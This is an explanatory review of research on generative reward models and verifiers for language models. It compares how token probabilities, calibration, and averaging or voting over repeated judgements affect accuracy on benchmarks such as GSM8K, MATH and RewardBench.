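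Other examples are less clear-cut. In a MATH problem about the equation of a line, the solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to (3/2)x − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The discriminative verifier gives it 0.827. GenRM-CoT gives it 0.438, the score that would result if 14 of the 32 verifications had firmly accepted the solution and 18 had firmly rejected it. A correct verdict can also follow from muddled text. In a problem about a discount on ice cream, GenRM-CoT correctly gives a wrong solution a low score, 0.0487, but the printed verification calculates that the customer gets six scoops and then gives the answer as 4.

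### Best-of-N results

For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on Google's small open Gemma models and used them to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini alone solved 73% of the test problems. This rose to 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter GenRM-CoT chose among 16 solutions to each problem. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the score on a 500-problem sample of MATH from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions to each.

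These gains are measured from a single unchecked answer, and any competent verifier would achieve part of them. The results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, separate the two effects (% of problems solved):

| Subject | Single answer | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
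| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

In abstract algebra, GenRM-CoT gains 15.6 points and the discriminative verifier gains 12.1. Across subjects, GenRM-CoT leads by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger leads in the harder subjects, which are further from the training problems. Averaging over verifications doesn't explain the whole lead, because on college mathematics even a single verification could beat the discriminative verifier.

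On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five per problem. This reduces the computation spent on writing solutions but not on verifying them. Checking five solutions 32 times each takes 160 written verifications, whereas the discriminative verifier scores 32 solutions in 32 short passes.

The largest gain came on two word puzzles: joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. The share solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved with the same candidates. A program had written the training verifications for these puzzles, so they contained no errors. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. Training also mattered more than raw ability. A majority vote over 32 verdicts from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which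 was prompted to verify GSM8K solutions but not trained to, did worse than the much smaller Gemma verifiers.

### Comparing two answers with two tokens

For tasks with no correct final answer to check, Mahan and colleagues put both answers of a preference pair in one prompt and ask a model which is better. The model replies with the token "A" or "B", and the probabilities of these two tokens show how strongly it prefers one answer. Their GenRM outputs the token immediately and is trained to minimise −log p(I | x, y₁, y₂), where I is now the token for the answer the annotator preferred. A second version, CoT-GenRM, writes out its reasoning before the token.

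To use such a model for RLHF, one needs a reward for a single answer. Mahan and colleagues get it by comparing the answer y with a fixed reference answer. If p is the probability that y wins, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Reversing the calculation for scalar models turns a probability of 0.82 into a reward of 1.5. The researchers note that the probability p can be either the token's probability or the share of votes in repeated sampling. A unanimous vote makes p equal to 1 and the reward infinite, so vote counts would need some smoothing.

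The reasoning version has no reference solutions to learn from, so the researchers adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The model judges each training pair once, and in the variant called STaR-SFT it then trains on the judgements that picked the right answer. STaR-DPO also uses the wrong ones. It sets a piece of reasoning r_w that led to the right choice I_w against one, r_l, that led to the wrong choice I_l, and minimises

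$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between the two. The formula is a Bradley–Terry loss applied to judgements instead of answers. It trains the model to make reasoning that ends in the right choice more likely relative to reasoning that ends in the wrong one, which CLoud's loss does not do. Both variants train for three rounds, and each round uses a new third of the data.

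All the models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, it chose correctly on only 52.3% of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general dataset, when it had to answer at once, and on 67.8% when asked to reason first. After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley–Terry model, PairRM, the direct GenRM and STaR-DPO all reached about 74%. STaR-SFT, which learns only from the model's successes, stayed at 67.4%, so this training did not help on this dataset.

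The differences appear outside the training distribution. On RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored about 82% and the direct GenRM 78.9%, with the Bradley–Terry model and PairRM lower still. Much of STaR-DPO's advantage came from the Safety category, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for PairRM, the best of the others. The gap was wider after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. The models that write no reasoning got about 94% of held-out pairs right, more than STaR-DPO's 90.2%. But on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which covers similar skills with different prompts, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the direct GenRM 70.8%, and the Bradley–Terry model below the 50% expected by chance. In the other categories, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained model. As with Zhang and colleagues' headline figures, the results for the generative models combine 32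 samples, here by majority vote.

Mahan and colleagues also tried an approach closer to Zhang and colleagues' use of a reference. They told a model which answer was better, asked it to explain why, and trained on the explanations. The resulting "rationalizer" did as well as STaR-DPO on familiar data and much worse on RewardBench, and it lost ground there with each round of training on UltraInteract (accuracy in %, 32 votes):

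| Round | STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | STaR-DPO, RewardBench | Rationalizer, UltraInteract | Rationalizer, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Their explanation is that a model that knows the answer reasons differently from one that has to find it, the same mismatch that Ankner and colleagues blamed for the failure of borrowed critiques. Training on reasoning written by GPT-4 gave a similar result. After one round, the model scored 69.6% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on its own reasoning, but it recovered to 78.3% after two more rounds on its own reasoning. However, a model that began with reasoning from the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the same schedule, so returning to self-written reasoning doesn't always help. It is also unclear why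 Zhang and colleagues' verifiers carried over so well to harder mathematics, since their training texts came from a model that could see a reference. Their filtering may have helped, or arithmetic errors may be easier to explain in a way that transfers.

Pairwise models also have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, with the order swapped. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, show that token probabilities make this remedy work better. Suppose the model prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The written choices, A and then B, cancel out, but the average probability is 0.65, so A wins. For an untrained Llama-3.1-8B that reasoned first, averaging the probabilities instead of the choices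 raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%.

### Rating tokens and graded scores

"Yes" and "No" suit a solution that is right or wrong. For qualities that come in degrees, a prompt can ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and weight each rating by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot p(i)$$

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced this score in *G-EVAL* to evaluate summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that models nearly always write whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, and that one rating, such as 3, tends to dominate, so many texts of different quality get the same rating.

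A small example with invented probabilities shows how the weighting helps:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Summary B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |

Greedy decoding gives both summaries a 3. The weighted score ranks A higher because most of A's remaining probability is above 3 and most of B's is below. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most probable rating gives many different distributions the same score, which discards the differences between them.

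GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities at the time, so *G-EVAL* estimated them by sampling 20 ratings for each text. If the text before the rating is fixed, the average of many sampled ratings approaches the weighted score, which a single pass gives exactly when the probabilities are available. With 20 samples each, Summary A would still fail to score higher than Summary B about one time in ten. More samples can reduce that error, but a weighted score read directly from the probabilities changes only if the model writes a new critique.

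In *G-EVAL*, the weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means identical order) from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. By another measure, Kendall's τ, GPT-4's whole-number ratings did slightly better, which the researchers attributed to how τ treats ties.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with three general-purpose models and Prometheus-2-7B, a model specialised in evaluation, as judges. The weighted score was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 cases. With a scale from 1 to 9 and no written explanation, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain almost all of Llama's gain. Its most probable ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and a tie counts as half a point. The weighted score ranked the right answer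 higher on 69% of those pairs, which adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or nearly seven percentage points.

They also report that a written explanation often makes the weighted score worse. When Llama wrote an explanation before rating, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, and the spread of its ratings fell by about two fifths. Once the model has written out one line of reasoning, its rating mostly reflects that line and no longer its initial uncertainty. The results for GenRM-CoT seem to contradict this, but the conditions differ in ways that probably matter. Llama had no special training as a judge and wrote one brief explanation by greedy decoding, whereas GenRM-CoT was trained on filtered verifications and averaged its scores over 32 generated verifications. Wang and colleagues list the lack of such averaging among their study's limitations.

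Later work has tried longer scales. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which judges records of the steps that AI agents take, found that accuracy at picking the correct record from a pair rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale grew to 20 rating tokens. In 100 runs on one example pair, the weighted score ranked the correct record higher 69 times with a 5-point scale and 77 times with a 20-point scale. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate how harmful a model's responses are on a scale from 0 to 100.

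But finer scales don't always help. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 points to 99, the weighted score's accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 79.3% for Llama and fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range changes with the judge and the dataset, though weighted scores usually beat the single most probable rating. A developer would therefore have to test a scale on their own task, but the case for weighting is fairly strong on any scale.

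### Is a score of 0.8 an 80% chance?

A verifier is calibrated if 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two common measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's score and its share of correct answers. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the streaming problem, the discriminative verifier's score of 0.999 adds a squared error of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, while GenRM-CoT's 0.0015 adds almost nothing.

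Good calibration doesn't guarantee good selection. If half of all solutions are correct, a verifier that gives every one of them 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for best-of-N. A verifier can also select well without being calibrated, because squaring every score doesn't change which is highest. But squaring can change which solution has the highest average. Suppose two verifications give solution A 0.9 and 0.1, and give solution B 0.55 both times. B has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50. If a badly calibrated verifier outputs the squares of these scores, A wins by 0.41 to 0.30. Calibration therefore matters more when a system combines several judgements than when it uses one.

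In principle, training pushes the direct verifier towards calibrated scores. If 70% of the solutions that look alike to the model are correct, its average loss on them is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. But this calibration holds for the training mix, and Zhang and colleagues always train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. On GSM8K, 73% of Gemini's solutions are correct, so by Bayes' rule a perfectly learned score of 0.5 corresponds to a 73% chance of being right, and a score of 0.2 to a 40% chance. Converting the scores this way doesn't change the order of the solutions.

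The same argument is less reassuring for GenRM-CoT. Its training set was filtered to keep only verifications that end in the correct verdict, so the model can learn to predict "Yes" or "No" from the verification's conclusion. The probability then measures how clearly the text points to a verdict and is a poor measure of the risk that the text is wrong. Such probabilities are probably close to 0 or 1, with only the average over many verifications reflecting real uncertainty, as the 0.438 in the MATH example does.

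Untrained models have further problems. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of generating an answer and the probability that it is correct are different quantities. A model that is 70% sure of an answer gets the most questions right by always giving that answer, which means generating it with probability 1. On this view, it is unsurprising that earlier studies found language models poorly calibrated, and more so after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

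Training for verification can correct much of this. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B gave most solutions 10 out of 10 before this training, and about half the solutions at each rating were correct. After training, its ratings spread over the scale and followed the actual share of correct solutions much more closely. These were written ratings, so the result applies to token probabilities only by analogy. Wang and colleagues measured token probabilities directly and found that replacing the most probable rating with the weighted score lowered the squared error on RewardBench from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama and from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the error was always lowest if it wrote no explanation first.

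## How much did repeated sampling help in the original experiments?

The papers that introduced CLoud, GenRM-CoT, Critic-RM and the pairwise GenRM each tested whether more judgements make the reward more accurate. Voting helped in several of them. CLoud gained less than a point, and only on reasoning tasks. Critic-RM gained up to 0.9 points on RewardBench overall, the pairwise GenRM gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and GenRM-CoT solved more grade-school problems at every model size. These figures can't be compared directly because the papers use different tests, temperatures and baselines.

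The table gives accuracy in % and gains in percentage points. An asterisk marks an approximate value read off a chart's axis, and a dash means the paper's text gives no number.

| Model | Test | k | Temperature | Combined by | One judgement | k judgements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud 8B | RewardBench, Reasoning | up to 16 | 0.5 | mean reward | 87* | – | at most 0.70 |
| CLoud 70B | RewardBench, Reasoning | up to 16 | 0.5 | mean reward | 94* | – | at most 0.49 |
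| CLoud, both sizes | RewardBench, other categories | up to 16 | 0.5 | mean reward | – | – | none |
| CLoud, both sizes | ArenaHard, best of 2 to 16 | 16 | 0.5 | mean reward | – | – | none |
| CLoud 70B, rebuilt for the Critic-RM paper | RewardBench | 32 | 0.95 | mean reward | 87.6 | 88.5 | 0.9 |
| Critic-RM, summary version | RewardBench | 32 | 0.95 | mean reward | 89.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking version | RewardBench | 32 | 0.95 | mean reward | 90.5 | 91.0 | 0.5 |
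| Pairwise GenRM, trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 32 | 1.0 | majority vote | – | – | 1.6 |
| Pairwise GenRM, trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 32 | 1.0 | majority vote | – | – | 3.8 |
| Pairwise GenRM, trained on UltraInteract | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | 32 | 1.0 | majority vote | – | – | 4.6 |
| Pairwise GenRM, trained on UltraInteract | RewardBench | 32 | 1.0 | majority vote | – | – | 4.9 |
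| GenRM-CoT 9B | GSM8K, best of 16 | 32 | – | mean probability of "Yes" | – | 93.4 | positive |
| GenRM-CoT | MMLU college mathematics, best of 32 | 32 | – | mean probability of "Yes" | above 53.0 | 56.1 | under 3.1 |

### Averaging the output of a reward head

Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques of each answer in RewardBench, averaged the rewards, and compared the result with a single greedy critique. Averaging improved accuracy in the Reasoning category but not in Chat, Chat-Hard or Safety. They note that the lack of improvement in those three categories agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings on other tasks in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024).

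The gains of 0.70 and 0.49 points are the largest at any number of critiques, so a developer who fixed k in advance might gain slightly less. If the other three categories stay level, a gain of 0.70 in one category raises the RewardBench average by less than 0.2 points. For the same model, the first critique had raised the average by 4.65 points. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the small gains, because the chart shows the smaller model scoring only about 45% on Chat-Hard, and more critiques didn't help there either.

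In best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, Ankner and colleagues got the same win rate from averaging 16 critiques per candidate as from using one greedy critique, at both model sizes. With 16 candidates, averaging took 256 critiques per prompt instead of 16.

To find out which reasoning problems benefit from repeated sampling, the researchers divided the Reasoning category by length, using the average number of sentences in the two answers as a rough count of reasoning steps. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of critiques only on problems with one or two steps. On longer problems, accuracy fell after eight critiques. The researchers conclude that averaging is most useful for short solutions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and small groups within one category. Sentence count is also a poor measure of steps in computer code, which the category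 includes.

Yu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud and got larger gains from repeated sampling. With 32 critiques per answer at a temperature of 0.95, their version gained 1.7 points on Reasoning and 2.5 on Safety, where the original had gained nothing. Its accuracy stayed the same on Chat and fell by 0.4 points on Chat-Hard. The summary version of Critic-RM gained 2.7 points on Reasoning and 1.4 on Safety, and the ranking version gained 1.0 on each. Across both versions, the changes on Chat and Chat-Hard ranged from −0.5 to +0.4. Yu and colleagues count Safety among the reasoning-heavy tasks because the model has to decide whether to reject a response.

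Temperature may explain part of the difference between the two versions of CLoud. Critiques sampled at a temperature of 0.5 stay closer to the most probable text and to each other, and similar critiques tend to produce similar rewards, so averaging them helps little. But Yu and colleagues also used twice as many critiques, started from an instruction-tuned model, and trained on different data. Neither paper reports a test that changes only the temperature. The original 70-billion-parameter model also had less room to improve on Reasoning, where it scored about 94% on the chart, compared with 87.6% for the rebuilt model.

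Better critiques raised accuracy more than more critiques did. The rebuilt CLoud scored 88.5% on RewardBench with 32 critiques per answer, while the ranking version of Critic-RM scored 90.5% with one. The summary version of Critic-RM needed 32 critiques to reach the same 90.5%.

Yu and colleagues also list results for the Self-taught Evaluator, a judge built on Llama-3-70B that has no reward head. It compares two answers and writes its choice as plain text. With 32 judgements, its accuracy rose from 88.3% to 88.7%, a smaller gain than for any of the three models with a reward head. This is only one judge with its own training data, but it shows that a text-only verdict does not guarantee a larger gain from voting.

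### Averaging probabilities and counting choices

On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues tested GenRM-CoT verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose with the number of verifications for all three, and two verifications were enough to beat the single one from greedy decoding. The largest verifier solved 93.4% of the problems with 32 verifications. The rest of the curve appears only in a chart, and Zhang and colleagues do not state where it levels off.

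The researchers also tried adding up the verifier's scores for solutions with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. This helped on MATH but raised the GSM8K result only from 93.4% to 93.5%, which they say was probably because there was almost no room left for improvement.

One of the printed examples shows how averaging can help. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of her time went into editing. The solution divides 90 by 7.5, which mixes minutes with hours, and gets 12% instead of 20%. The printed verification catches the mistake, but the average score over all 32 verifications is 0.25, as it would be if 8 firmly accepted the solution and 24 firmly rejected it. In that case, a system relying on one sampled verification would have a one-in-four chance of giving the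 wrong solution a high score, while an average over 32 would almost never exceed one half.

On the harder college mathematics test, GenRM-CoT with 32 verifications led the discriminative verifier by 3.1 points. A single verification could already put it ahead, so the other 31 added less than 3.1 points.

Mahan and colleagues sampled 32 judgements from the pairwise GenRM at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95, so the model drew each token only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Voting helped on all four tests, and it helped more on UltraInteract's reasoning problems than on UltraFeedback's general instructions.

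Mahan and colleagues do not say in the text which of their models made these gains, but it is most likely STaR-DPO, their strongest. If so, after training on UltraFeedback it needed voting to beat the direct GenRM, which writes no reasoning, on RewardBench. It scored 81.9% with 32 votes, and subtracting the 3.8 points leaves 78.1% for one judgement, slightly below the direct model's 78.9%. Voting cannot explain its lead of more than 16 points over the direct model on RewardBench's Reasoning category after training on UltraInteract.

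The untrained Llama model scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it had to choose immediately, and 75.2% (77.8% in another passage of the paper) when it reasoned first and took a majority vote. Since voting adds fewer than five points elsewhere in the paper, most of this improvement probably comes from the reasoning.

### How the test affects the size of the gain

Majority voting can look useful because the baseline is weak. Suppose a judge that writes no reasoning gives the right choice in a pair a probability of 0.7. One choice sampled at temperature 1 is right 70% of the time, and the majority of 32 is right about 99% of the time, an apparent gain of 29 points. But greedy decoding picks the more probable token, so it is always right on this pair and needs only one judgement.

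Ankner et al. and Zhang et al. both report greedy decoding as a baseline. Yu et al. probably also used it for their single critiques, since they mention sampling at test time only for the runs with 32 critiques. Mahan et al. seem to measure their gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points from a single judgement sampled at temperature 1.0, so some of those gains may only recover accuracy lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily.

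Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy also respond differently to the same noise. Suppose that one verification always accepts a correct solution and accepts a wrong one a quarter of the time, as may have happened with Carol's song. The system then picks at random among the accepted solutions. Averaging many verifications would bring its accuracy close to 100% in each of these cases:

- With one correct and one wrong solution, as in a pairwise test, a single verification of each leads to the right pick 87.5% of the time, so averaging adds about 12 points.
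- With one correct solution among 16, the right pick happens only about 25% of the time, because nearly four of the wrong solutions also pass on average. Averaging adds about 75 points.
- With 12 correct solutions among 16, which is close to the average for Gemini's attempts at GSM8K, the pick is right about 93% of the time, and averaging adds about 7 points.

The verifier is equally noisy in all three cases, yet the gain differs by a factor of ten. The best-of-N gain can be larger or smaller than the pairwise gain from the same model, depending on how many candidates are correct. Real verifiers also make errors that recur in every sample, and averaging can't remove those.

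Best-of-N selection also does not guarantee a gain, as CLoud's result on ArenaHard shows. ArenaHard uses a model to compare each answer with a competitor's, and choosing a slightly better answer may not change the result.

At the same k, a pointwise model also needs twice as many critiques per preference pair as a pairwise model. With k = 32, a pointwise model such as Critic-RM needs 64 critiques, 32 for each answer, while a pairwise model needs 32.

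### Checkable tasks, reward heads and token probabilities

The gains varied most clearly with the kind of task. Ankner and colleagues found gains only on Reasoning, and Yu and colleagues found them mainly on Reasoning and Safety. Mahan and colleagues gained 4.6 points on held-out UltraInteract pairs and 1.6 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested only tasks with a checkable answer. A wrong solution usually contains a definite error, which a model may catch in some judgements and miss in others, so combining the judgements can help. Two acceptable chat answers may differ only in style, and a model with a fixed preference for one style is likely to show it in every critique.

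The result for the pairwise GenRM trained on UltraFeedback fits this pattern less easily. It gained 3.8 points on RewardBench, which includes a lot of ordinary chat. Mahan and colleagues do not break this gain down by category, so it may still come mostly from Reasoning and Safety.

The finding that CLoud gains only on short solutions does not seem to apply to every model either. GenRM-CoT still improved with more verifications on GSM8K, where problems usually take several steps. It was trained on filtered verifications that check a solution one step at a time, whereas CLoud was trained on unfiltered critiques of the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that unfiltered critiques would lead to poor verification on reasoning tasks, though they did not test CLoud.

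It is harder to tell whether the reward head itself limits the gain. On RewardBench, the three 70-billion-parameter models with reward heads gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points, while the pairwise GenRM gained 3.8 or 4.9. But the pairwise GenRM has only 8 billion parameters and made more errors before voting. Voting removed 5% to 9% of single-judgement errors for the models with reward heads, and about 17% for STaR-DPO, if the 3.8-point gain belongs to that model. The remaining gap could come from the higher temperature or the weaker baseline as easily as from the missing reward head.

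The pairwise GenRM is also poor evidence about token probabilities, because its vote counts written choices and ignores how probable each was. GenRM-CoT does average probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on RewardBench, and Yu and colleagues did not include it among the methods they rebuilt. Isolating the effect of the output requires testing several designs on the same base model, which Liu and colleagues did for the DeepSeek-GRM paper.

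## What did the DeepSeek comparison find?

Liu and colleagues rebuilt several kinds of reward model on the same base model and sampled each up to eight times. Eight judgements raised CLoud's score by 0.3 percentage points over a single sampled judgement, an ordinary judge's by 0.6, and their own text-only model DeepSeek-GRM's by 2.7. These figures are the main evidence that repeated sampling helps semi-scalar models little. But a single greedy judgement is better than a single sampled one and takes the same compute. The difference between the models is much smaller when measured from greedy decoding, with CLoud gaining 0.1 points and DeepSeek-GRM 0.7.

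### One base model and four test scores

Liu and colleagues rebuilt four methods on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. These were CLoud, LLM-as-a-Judge, and two scalar models, one of the Bradley–Terry type and one like PairRM. They trained each method on whatever part of DeepSeek-GRM's training data it could use. A Bradley–Terry loss, for instance, can't learn from an example with only one answer. They also tested the judge with a token probability as its score, which makes it semi-scalar.

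DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers to a prompt together, writes its own criteria and a critique, and then writes a whole-number score for each answer. Unlike CLoud's training, its training rewards correct judgements.

All sampling used a temperature of 0.5. The overall score is the unweighted average of the accuracies on RewardBench, each of the two parts of PPE, and RMB. The table gives this score as a percentage and gains in percentage points.

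| Model | Greedy | Voting@1 | Voting@8 | Gain over one sample | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge with token probability | – | – | 68.1 | +1.1 (from the plain judge) | +0.3 (from the plain judge) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

Averaging four benchmarks hides small effects on particular kinds of task. Ankner and colleagues found that extra critiques helped the original CLoud by at most 0.7 points, in one of RewardBench's four categories. An effect of that size would raise the overall score here by about 0.04 points, which would be lost to rounding. So although CLoud's gain in this test was tiny, extra critiques may still give it a useful gain on some narrower kind of task.

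The scalar models scored 68.6 (Bradley–Terry) and 69.0 (PairRM), and repeated sampling can't change those scores. With a single critique, CLoud scored only 0.1 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model, so the critique added very little on this base model and these tests. Ankner and colleagues had measured a lead of about five points from a single critique, and Yu and colleagues a lead of 1.2, both on RewardBench alone.

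### The cost of switching sampling on

Switching from greedy decoding to a single sample lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for CLoud, 0.8 for the judge and 2.0 for DeepSeek-GRM. The gains that Liu and colleagues report include recovering these losses. Of DeepSeek-GRM's 2.7-point gain, 2.0 points only return it to its greedy accuracy. Even with eight votes, the judge remains 0.2 points below its accuracy with a single greedy verdict.

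One reason to measure from one sample is that it keeps the temperature fixed and changes only k, which isolates how strongly a model responds to more judgements. The researchers wanted to know this, and by that measure DeepSeek-GRM is clearly the most responsive of the four. For a developer deciding whether to use eight judgements, the relevant comparison is with greedy decoding, which needs only one, so the last column of the table is the one to use.

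The choice of baseline also changes which model scores higher. With one random sample each, CLoud beats DeepSeek-GRM by 68.5 to 67.9. DeepSeek-GRM leads by 1.2 points with greedy decoding and by 1.8 with eight judgements. A single greedy judgement from DeepSeek-GRM, at 69.9, also beats the average of eight from CLoud, at 68.8. Most of DeepSeek-GRM's advantage in practice therefore comes from the quality of its individual judgements, and voting adds a smaller amount.

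Only DeepSeek-GRM was tested with more than eight samples. With 32 it reached 71.0, 3.1 points above one sample and 1.1 above greedy decoding. The first three doublings, from 1 to 8 samples, added 0.9 points each on average, and the next two added 0.2 each. So even the model that gains most has nearly levelled off under plain voting. CLoud has no result at 32 samples, but it gained only 0.3 points from 1 to 8, so there is little reason to expect much from two more doublings.

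These losses also strengthen the doubt about the pairwise GenRM's gains from voting, which seem to be measured from a single judgement sampled at temperature 1.0. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowered DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.0 points, so a similar or larger loss in GenRM's baseline could account for a good part of its gains. This is only a suspicion, because GenRM is a different model with different training.

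### The missing token-probability score

The second semi-scalar model in the comparison is the judge that uses token probabilities. Its published gain of 1.1 points is nearly four times CLoud's, but it reflects both a switch from written choices to probabilities and an increase from one sample to eight. The plain judge scored 67.0 with one sampled verdict, and the judge using probabilities scored 68.1 with eight samples. Liu and colleagues list no score for probabilities with one sample.

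If that missing score is 67.0 + x, the probability readout contributes x points and voting contributes 1.1 − x. This semi-scalar model gains almost nothing from repeated sampling if x is 1.0, like CLoud, but gains more than the plain judge if x is 0. Nothing else in the table determines x. The only clean comparison is at eight samples, where reading probabilities instead of choices raises the score by 0.5 points, from 67.6 to 68.1.

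Part of that half-point may come from ties. When a judge compares two answers, eight votes can split four to four. If each sampled verdict has a 70% chance of being right, this happens in about 14% of runs. With ties settled by a coin toss, the final choice is right 87.4% of the time, the same as with seven votes, so the eighth vote adds no accuracy. Averaged probabilities almost never tie, and averaging also gives more weight to confident verdicts than to hesitant ones. This would be a benefit of a continuous score, but it appears only when the score is combined with voting, which makes it even harder to divide the 1.1 points between the two.

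### How faithful is the rebuilt CLoud?

Liu and colleagues' rebuild replaces the original's two heads on one trunk with two separate models. One writes the critique, and the other reads it and gives the reward. This removes the need to balance two losses and lets the scoring model use all its capacity for scoring. But the scoring model is no longer trained to write critiques, and that training may have helped the original interpret them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

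A more serious doubt is whether the critique model wrote the critiques in the scoring model's training data, which the paper leaves unclear. In Ankner and colleagues' tests, training the reward head on a stronger model's critiques lowered RewardBench scores by 3.0 to 5.6 points. DeepSeek-GRM leads CLoud by 1.2 points under greedy decoding, so a loss in that range on all four benchmarks would be more than twice the gap. If the rebuilt CLoud was trained on another model's critiques, its score of 68.7 could understate what the design can do.

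Borrowed critiques are a less likely explanation for the small gain from averaging. A head trained on them would give each new critique too much weight, so its reward should change a lot when a critique finds or misses an error, and averaging would have plenty of noise to remove. But the rebuilt CLoud lost only 0.2 points when sampling replaced greedy decoding, which suggests that its reward hardly depended on which critique it was given. Liu and colleagues also attribute the small gain to rewards that vary too little.

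Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud without filtering the critiques. This follows the original recipe, so the test is fair to CLoud, but CLoud was no longer the strongest semi-scalar model. Yu and colleagues had already shown that filtered critiques put Critic-RM two to three points above a CLoud model trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues didn't rebuild Critic-RM or GenRM-CoT, so we can conclude little from their result about semi-scalar models whose critiques have been checked for correctness, which gained the most in the earlier papers.

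CLoud also had less information than its competitors because it scores each answer alone. The judge and DeepSeek-GRM receive all the answers together and can detect, for example, that two solutions disagree at the third step. This may explain some of DeepSeek-GRM's lead. At Voting@8, CLoud also writes 16 critiques per pair, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 8 texts, although each of those texts covers both answers and is probably longer.

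The table that breaks down RewardBench scores by category appears to contain copying errors. The row for CLoud with greedy decoding repeats the judge's row, although the two models have different totals. The rows for the two scalar models also seem to be swapped, since the category scores in each row average to the other model's total. The overall scores are in a separate table, so the errors probably don't affect them. But without a correct greedy row, readers can't tell whether the rebuilt CLoud gained only in Reasoning, as the original did.

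### Are differences this small real?

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals with these scores, but a rough estimate is possible. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 83% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is about 0.7 percentage points. A second benchmark of the same size and difficulty could easily give a result one point higher or lower.

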